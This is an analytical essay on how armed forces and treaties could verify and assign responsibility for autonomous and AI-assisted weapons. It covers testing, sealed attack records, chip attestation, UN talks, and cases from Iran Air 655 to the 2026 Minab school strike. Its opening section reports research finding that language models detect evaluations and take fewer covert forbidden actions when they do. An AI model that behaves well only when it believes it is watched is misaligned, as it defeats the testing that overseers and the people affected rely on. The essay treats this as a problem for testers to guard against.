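Wording can also affect results a great deal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and punctuation, and saw one model's accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. That model was small by today's standards, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But soldiers under fire abbreviate, misspell and interrupt themselves, and a test that uses only tidy orders misses this. Testing 50 battle scenes, each with ten wordings and 20 repetitions, produces 10,000 runs but covers only 50 scenes.

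The most serious difficulty is that some models behave differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the people in the study. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, found that recognising a test also affects what models do. Models took fewer forbidden covert actions when their written reasoning showed that they recognised a test than when it did not.

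A model that is careful whenever it detects a test, but otherwise makes one error in 50, could pass 30,000 trials without revealing that error rate. More trials will not help unless they look like ordinary use. An army could run the model silently alongside real operations, without acting on its output, and compare its answers with what officers decided. This would test the model on realistic requests without the danger of relying on its answers, though a silent trial cannot show how officers would react to its mistakes.

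Developers can find some faults before an armed force sees the model, and they can stop its release. For example, a developer's tests might show that a new model does not reliably stay within the scope its users have authorised. The directive tries to prevent a similar fault in weapons, such as a weapon authorised to search one valley extending its search to the next. The developer could hold the model back until it had fixed the problem, but it might be reluctant to do so if a rival was about to release a competing model. An armed force that relies on a supplier's tests therefore needs to see the results itself.

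### A verification file

The Pentagon could collect this evidence in one file for each weapon, and require the same kind of file for a language model that proposes targets. Much of the content below follows from the directive, but the numerical limit, the test plan fixed in advance and the special tests for language models go beyond it.

Most of the file would be secret, so its inspectors would need security clearances. Congress can still insist that something be published. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) points out in a letter that when the test office sends Congress a classified report, the law also requires an unclassified version. A public summary could give the number of trials and failures, and the conditions that testers left out, without telling an enemy how to fool the weapon. Other states would still have little reason to believe the summary, since they could not inspect the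 records behind it.

| Item in the file | Who would produce it | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted targets, places and times, a definition of wrongful attack and the highest acceptable rate | The armed service that wants the weapon, with Pentagon lawyers | The senior reviewers, the test office and the congressional defence committees |
| The exact versions of the model, software, sensors and filters that were in the tests | The developer and the prime contractor | The test office and the service's own testers |
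| A test plan, fixed before the trials begin | The service's testers | The test office, which would approve it, and GAO |
| Every result, including failures and abandoned versions | The service's testers and the developer | The test office and GAO, with an unclassified summary for the public |
| A comparison of the trials with expected use, and of simulations with live tests | The service's testers and intelligence staff | The test office |
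| A record of attempts to deceive or take over the weapon | A hostile test team that does not answer to the developer or the programme's managers | The senior reviewers and the test office, with the developer seeing what it needs to fix faults |
| For language models, results from repeated requests, varied wording and silent trials | The developer before delivery, and the service's testers on the classified network | The test office and cleared outside specialists |
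| Trials of whether operators understand the weapon and can stop it in time | The units that will use it | The test office and the senior reviewers |
| A log of every update, with the tests that followed it | The developer and the service | The test office |
| Records of faults and wrongful attacks after fielding | The units that use the weapon | The Pentagon's inspector general, GAO and the congressional defence committees |
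| Any exemption or waiver, with the reasons for it | The officials who granted it | The inspector general and the congressional defence committees |

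## Proving to outsiders that a human approved an attack

A rival state, or the family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon, might want to know whether a person approved a particular attack. They could learn very little from the weapon itself, and they could not inspect its verification file as cleared officials could. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

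### Why inspectors cannot see human control

Suppose a drone finds vehicles, tracks them and shows an operator a list of targets, and the operator presses a button to fire. The software already does everything except give the order. Two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). The drone would look the same in either mode, and its crew could change the setting back before an inspector arrived.

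In nuclear arms control, states have watched each other's missiles with satellites, and trained experts have been able to check physical measurements against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent yet, because methods for interpreting neural networks do not give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, since inspectors could see whether a vehicle had room for people, but it would also rule out the remotely piloted drones that many armed forces already use.

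Reading the weapon's software would not prove human approval either. Inspectors would have to show that no part of the code allowed the weapon to fire without approval, and that the army had no other version ready to install. Gubrud and Altmann thought this "virtually impossible" and far too intrusive for states to accept. They instead looked for a way to show after an attack that a person had ordered it.

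### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but still allow remotely operated ones. It would exempt some human-supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, but would never let a machine decide to attack a person. An international organisation would inspect the permitted weapons. Each operator's console, and ideally each weapon, would carry a "glass box", a recording device whose hardware and software anyone could examine.

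The scheme depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel of a video gives a completely different hash. Nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash, so an army can hand over the hash without revealing what the video shows.

Suppose an operator is flying an armed drone from a base 300 kilometres away. She and her commander have each unlocked the console with a physical key that carries an identity code. At 14:06:05 the drone's software marks a lorry as a rocket launcher. The operator studies the video, selects the lorry at 14:06:40 and orders the attack with a separate action at 14:06:52. The console saves the video and data she saw, her commands, both identity codes, and camera footage of her hands and the screen.

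The console's glass box hashes this record and stores the result with the time of the order. When the drone fires at 14:06:54, its own glass box detects the launch, records the time and stores a hash of the drone's data. It also receives the console's hash over the radio link. The army keeps the full records. Some weeks later, inspectors visit the base, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times.

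Eight months later, journalists report that the lorry was carrying flour and that the drone attacked it without an order. The treaty organisation asks the state for its record of the strike, calculates the record's hash and compares it with the one the inspectors copied. It also checks that the order came before the shot, since an order given even two seconds afterwards could not have caused it. The state can keep part of the record secret only if it hashed that part separately at the time, because inspectors need everything that went into a hash to check it.

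### What a matching record proves

A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the glass box made the hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, the chance that a different file would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77. The state therefore cannot invent an operator's approval after journalists ask questions. The hash in the drone's glass box also shows that this drone was in contact with that console.

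But the record may have been false from the start. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A state that planned to deceive could have an actor press buttons on camera while software made the decisions.

A match also doesn't show that every attack left a record. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, and 50 of them come from autonomous weapons without glass boxes. Inspectors could check 500 hashes at random and find nothing wrong, because the 50 attacks are not on the list. They would have to start with a crater, a witness or a satellite picture and ask for the record of that attack. The deposited data includes a time but no place. An army that strikes 1,000 targets a day, as the United States did at the start of the war in Iran, makes about 14 strikes every 20 minutes on average, so the inspectors would need the state to tell them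 which record belonged to the crater. The state could answer that the enemy made the crater.

The weapon's own glass box could reveal a shot that nobody ordered, if the box survives the attack. A drone that fires a missile and flies home brings the box back, but a munition that dives into its target destroys it. Such a munition could transmit the box's data just before impact, though an enemy may be jamming the signal.

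A match also doesn't show that the operator used judgement, although the record may show that she didn't. If she approved 40 targets in two minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each, and an investigator could reasonably conclude that she was rubber-stamping. If she looked at one target for 30 seconds, she may have been thinking carefully or just waiting. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to require commanders to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine to recognise targets or even to process raw data. A commander who depended on Maven's labels would fail this standard, but taken literally it is unworkable, because even an infrared camera processes data before anyone sees a picture.

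The weapon may also have been able to fire without approval all along. An army could keep perfect records for ten years, then switch its drones to autonomous mode on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann argued that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing in that mode, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a shorter version of their argument, claimed that inspections and national intelligence would make the risks of cheating outweigh its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This was easier to believe in 2013 than it is today, because armed forces now build much of the same software for weapons with a human operator, so a secret programme would have less left to test.

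A thief who stole the deposited hashes could learn from the times stored with them how many attacks an army had made and when, which an enemy would like to know. Gubrud and Altmann overlooked this when they claimed that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". Waiting some months before depositing the hashes would reduce the damage. The scheme best suits an army that expects false accusations and wants to be able to refute them. A determined cheat could get round it, and Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it was only a sketch.

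### Proving which model ran

More recent proposals check the software instead of the operator. In remote attestation, a chip reports to an inspector elsewhere what it is running. The chip contains a secret key that its owner cannot read. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip hashes the model and settings it has loaded, adds the number and signs the result with the key. The inspector then compares the hash with that of the model the state has declared. The random number prevents the state from reusing an old answer, and the model never leaves the chip.

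Cloud companies already use attestation to protect customers who share the same machines. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between these systems and one that could resist a state with physical possession of the chip. The paper also describes a licensing version, in which a regulator periodically renews a chip's certificate and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate expires. This might work for a data centre, but an army is unlikely to accept it for a weapon, because a foreign regulator could disarm the army by not renewing the certificate.

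In another method from the paper, the developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used. A verifier later repeats parts of the training to check whether the results match. This can support a claim about how the developer made the model, but it can't show how a weapon used it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could report whether the chip had followed agreed rules, or could enforce them. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent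 chance of including at least one.

That gives some protection against a secret data centre, which needs thousands of chips, but a drone unit needs far fewer. With 100 compromised devices, the chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent. Inspectors would have to test roughly three devices in every 100 to raise it to 95 per cent, and some of those tests would set off the mechanism that disables the device.

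The rule "a human must approve each attack" is also hard to put in a form that a chip can check. A chip can detect that an approval signal has arrived, but not whether a person or a timer sent it. The paper leaves open how to translate arms control commitments into checkable rules, and acknowledges that a chip would have difficulty even detecting that it is controlling a drone. If the processor only reports and does not enforce, a state could stop the reports at any time. The paper suggests such an arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped reporting.

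| Method | What it could show | Main weakness on a battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed record of each attack | The state has not altered its record of the order | Some attacks may leave no record, and a munition may destroy its glass box |
| Remote attestation | Which model and settings the chip had loaded | The army has the chip in its hands and decides what to connect to it |
| Guarantee processor | Whether the chip followed agreed rules | The army may replace the chip, and human approval is hard to define as a rule |
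| Repeating parts of the training | How the developer trained the model | It gives no information about the weapon's use |

All the methods for checking models work better in a data centre than on a drone, because a server stays in one place, has a reliable connection and can be inspected. If a model on that server proposes targets, attestation could show which version ran and with which filters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a state could lock its civilian models to approved devices to show that they were not secretly running in military systems. An army could also add the attested hash of the model to the sealed record of each attack. Investigators would then know which software had classified the flour lorry as a rocket launcher, as well as who had approved the strike.

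### The nuclear promise of November 2024

The United States and China have made one commitment to human control without any of these means of verification. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting repeated the point.

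The sentence does not define human control or provide for inspections, so neither country can use it to check the other's launch procedures. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a software warning of incoming missiles still counts as being in control under the statement, even if the warning is false.

A promise may be worth having even if nobody can check it. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect several arms agreements that have no compliance measures, including bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. States find such promises easier to keep when breaking them would bring little advantage. Leaders have little to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, though a leader who feared a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation. The temptation is much greater with drones, because a swarm that attacks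 without waiting for approval may defeat one that waits. The nuclear statement is therefore a poor guide to whether states would keep an unverified promise about ordinary weapons.

### What the UN text requires

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. Most of the discussions have taken place in a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the group agreed on a report containing elements for a possible future instrument. The report is not legally binding.

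Before the group adopted the text, its chair said that the text defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do, not its intended purpose, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. On this reading, a drone with an autonomous mode would seem to fall under the definition even if its operator approved every shot, so a state could not avoid the rules by saying that the mode was switched off. An inspector would still have to find out whether the drone had such a mode.

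The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. States should ensure this control partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. The adopted text refers to "control and human judgment". Türkiye put on record that it does not take this to require constant direct control, or to rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised.

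Under the December draft, each state would conduct legal reviews of its own new weapons and of changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets, but would share its practices only voluntarily. Each state would also need "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that might have broken the laws of war. The draft provided for no outside inspectors and did not specify any records that an army must keep.

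A later draft, from July, came closer to requiring records. It required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability presumably means that investigators can reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, which they can hardly do without records. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair acknowledged some delegations' objection that terms in this part of the text had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. He tried to keep the terms by adding explanations. The final version dropped all four requirements, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blamed Russia, the United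 States and other states for weakening the text.

### A treaty or national rules

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty. Seventy of them belong to the convention and make up a majority of its members. Austria argued at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The Pentagon's unfinished rewrite of its own directive supports this argument.

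The ICRC also wants a treaty, one that goes beyond the group's text. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon. These rules would also help outside investigators. If an autonomous weapon may never target a person, a state that has killed someone on an empty road has to show that a human chose the target.

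Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that the United States and Israel also opposed the demand for binding rules within a short time. Britain and China did not take a side as openly, and asked for a new mandate that every party could accept.

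States that oppose a treaty make a serious argument that the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, and that a treaty nobody can verify would restrain the states that comply and give an advantage to those that cheat. But a national policy can't be verified either, and a rival has even less reason to trust it because the government can rewrite it alone. A treaty would at least commit states to the same definitions. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted their proposed treaty to make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them.

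### The November 2026 conference

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a treaty but did not get consensus. Russia's objections over procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats told InfoCom for its Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

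The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

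Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Such talks would probably be quicker, but the main producers of these weapons might not join. A non-governmental group does much of the monitoring for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. A similar group could investigate autonomous weapons, but a mine in a field is physical evidence of a breach, whereas the wreck of a drone may not show which mode it was in.

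The expert group could still add a duty to keep sealed records without asking any state for its source code. Because the text allows autonomous attacks within limits that people set, an army could seal those limits before launch. It might deposit the hash of an order that sends a munition to attack radars inside a ten-kilometre square for half an hour. If investigators later found a burnt-out bus 15 kilometres away, they could demand the order and see that the munition had left the permitted area. A dishonest army might seal several orders for the same flight and produce whichever fitted best. To prevent this, each launch would need a single numbered order, and inspectors would need to know how many munitions the army had started with.

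## Who is held responsible when a weapon system kills the wrong people

Investigators could learn from a sealed record who approved an attack and which software labelled the target, but they would still have to decide who should be punished and who should pay the victims' families. Armed forces faced these questions long before they used language models, because they have relied on highly automated air defences for decades. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The warship's computer had tracked the airliner correctly, but the Patriot system gave its crews false information.

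### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. The Airbus was on a short scheduled flight to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after detecting it, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

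The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that Aegis correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and sent a civilian identification code. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to judge. One operator saw a military code and announced an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his code reader aimed at the airport instead of following the airliner.

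When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. Some of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet and a speed of 445 knots. The tapes show it above 12,000 feet, still climbing, at about 380 knots. The correct altitude was on small read-outs at the officers' consoles, but the large screens used by the captain, William Rogers, could not show it in real time. His air-defence adviser passed on the false reports without looking at his own read-out. Another officer had called out that the plane might be commercial, and Rogers had acknowledged him by raising a hand. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

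Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, gives an explanation that also involves the Aegis system. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got correctly described the jet, not the airliner. The investigation's timeline gives this some support. A minute or two before the launch, an operator had called up 4474 and found an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that the crew attributed to the airliner. If Cox is right, the designers share the blame, because reusing a number within minutes makes such a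 mistake easy.

The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US Navy personnel. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, though Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about whether the false altitude reports had affected the outcome. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the reports "may have been pivotal" and issued the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably made no difference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he pointed out that Rogers already had permission to fire when the reports began. Crowe placed most of the responsibility on Iran for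 letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The defence secretary withdrew the letter, and Rogers later received a medal, the Legion of Merit, for his tour of duty.

Rogers did have to decide quickly under real danger, but Commander David Carlson of the nearby USS Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, partly because it was climbing and sent out no signals typical of a fighter. Cox reports that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes crew, with their better radar, knew more than he did. The Vincennes had also entered Iranian waters against standing orders, which the Pentagon at first left out of the public version of the investigation. An armed force that investigates itself has reasons to be lenient, and nobody outside the chain of command reviewed whether Rogers should have been in that position.

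Iran brought a case at the International Court of Justice, and under a 1996 settlement the United States provided $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. It described the payment as *ex gratia*, meaning that it admitted no legal duty to pay.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

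*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) identified several causes. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't compare their screen with the wider air picture. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to spot a false alarm.

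Ten days later a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a battery only to make its launchers ready, but the order caused it to fire because the system was in automatic firing mode. The missiles flew towards the false target and hit White's aircraft.

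The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed these failures in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between units and the system's largely automatic operation. It also noted that about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights had created millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

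No member of either crew is publicly known to have been punished, and no court is known to have held the US government or Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, liable. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members and their families, including White's, generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from military service.

It is hard to blame operators just for following or ignoring a machine, because the Patriot crews trusted a screen that was wrong and the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs. If an army trains its crews to trust the system and gives them a minute to decide, the people who chose that training and bought that system carry much of the responsibility for what follows. Inquiries that concentrate on the last few minutes before a launch can easily miss those people.

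### Why the airliner's families lost in court

Families of some of the passengers sued the US government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). People can sue the federal government only with its consent, which Congress has given for many negligence claims but not for those arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". The United States had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that "time of war" covered any significant armed conflict.

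The court gave three reasons for the exception. First, Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make soldiers cautious in battle. Second, war harms huge numbers of innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by American negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for acting to protect their own lives. The second reason is the weakest, because the passengers were easy to identify and the US government was able to pay their families without compensating everyone else the war had harmed.

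The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but the court extended the government's protection to them. It held that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force, and added that it made no difference whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". The case therefore ended before anyone had to prove that the displays or the track numbers were badly designed.

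A broader rule, the government contractor defence, protects manufacturers outside combat too. The Supreme Court created it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), six days before the Vincennes fired. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash during training, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required that design. A manufacturer is protected in such a case if it can show all of the following:

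- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The reasoning behind this defence is that designers of military equipment have to balance safety against other needs. The government cannot be sued for the balance it chooses, so a jury should not be able to punish the manufacturer for carrying out that choice. The defence is much weaker for standard products. If an army orders a cooling unit of a certain power and leaves the rest of the design to the manufacturer, the army did not choose the faulty wiring that starts a fire.

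### *Hencely* and contractors in war zones

The Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection on 22 April 2026. The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him before the man could reach a larger crowd, and was left permanently disabled. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised the bomber, who had checked out tools he did not need for his job, built a bomb with them and walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour.

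Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat. The US Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the combat exception protects the government's own decisions, not contractor conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave them unsupervised.

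Justice Samuel Alito objected that the military had known about the bomber's Taliban past and had cleared him for work anyway. Because the government is immune, Fluor might have to pay all the compensation even if the military shared the blame. He also expected both sides to demand secret documents and to question commanders about their decisions. An AI supplier would likewise worry about having to pay the damages if an army ignored its warnings.

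The ruling makes records of who decided what more valuable. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains that courts must now examine the particular conduct instead of applying a blanket rule for war zones. Robert Wagman of the law firm Bracewell (2026) advised that contractors who take a shortcut should make sure they can prove the government told them to. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their prices and approach to risk.

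*Hencely* weakens *Koohi* without clearly overturning it. A manufacturer can no longer count on protection just because its product failed in a war. But a contractor's carelessness harmed Hencely, an American soldier, while the airliner's passengers died because the military decided to fire. A court could still say that the military's decision is protected and that the manufacturer owed nothing to the people targeted. A foreign family would have to show that a defect the government never approved caused the death, and then persuade a court that the manufacturer owed them any care.

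AI suppliers may also find *Boyle* harder to use than aircraft makers do. A general language model resembles the cooling unit more than the helicopter, because the Pentagon does not specify how the developer should train it. Google might have particular difficulty, because it says it supplies commercial models on standard terms for classified use. An "any lawful use" clause would not help much, because it does not specify how the model must work.

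### What states owe, and the review of new weapons

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts widely use as a statement of the law, hold a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A state can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software, because its soldiers chose to use that software. But it is responsible only if it broke a rule of international law, and not every civilian death is a violation. The main rule here is that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

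A private supplier's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or had given the supplier governmental powers. Training a model in California would rarely meet that test, but soldiers' use of the model to choose a target would count as the state's conduct because the armed forces are part of the state.

Victims often have nowhere to bring such a claim. Iran could take the airliner case to the International Court of Justice because it relied on civil aviation treaties, and even then the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. Those treaties would not help a lorry driver's family.

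States are also supposed to identify unlawful weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews. Article 36 does not provide for an outside reviewer or require states to publish their findings. It also does little about mistakes in use. Aegis and Patriot could both pass a review easily, since each can be aimed at lawful targets. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a review.

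### When a mistake becomes a crime

An officer who mistakes an airliner for a fighter lacks the intent or knowledge that war crimes generally require. However, some tribunals have accepted recklessness as sufficient, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

Command responsibility makes a superior guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible if he knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply when a machine makes the error, because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would instead have to charge the commander with his own act, such as launching a weapon that he knew could not tell soldiers from civilians.

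Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), an article on international criminal law, examines who is responsible when private companies shape the use of force long before a battle. A supplier can be guilty of aiding a crime, but the required state of mind is demanding. The Rome Statute requires that the supplier helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other tribunals have required only that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the supplier knew it would assist the crime.

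Courts have sentenced businessmen to prison or death under the knowledge standard. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying poison gas to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. Dutch courts convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas in the 1980s. A company that sells a general model to an army is in a different position, because most uses of the model are lawful. Its position would change if it learned that a unit was using the model for unlawful attacks and kept helping that unit. The International Criminal Court can try only people, so it would have to charge the company's managers.

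Suppliers have an incentive not to monitor how soldiers use their models, because what they learn may make them complicit, while not knowing gives them a defence. Legislators who want suppliers to monitor their products should protect those that report what they find and stop helping.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike led to the most relevant official inquiry so far, in which the Pentagon considered how staff had used the Maven Smart System. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* noted in September that the Pentagon had not released the full findings, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

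The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that by about 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound, and that images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

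Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven had helped staff cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and none of their members had reviewed the site. The public accounts do not establish that AI chose the school. Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said people kept the final decision on what to attack.

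Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts also said that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons not to attack. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though not that Palantir had a duty to supply it earlier. The moral case against the company would be stronger if it had known that officers already believed Maven was doing this.

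In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes on the same day, one of them in Minab. That standard is lower than a criminal court would require, and the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike.

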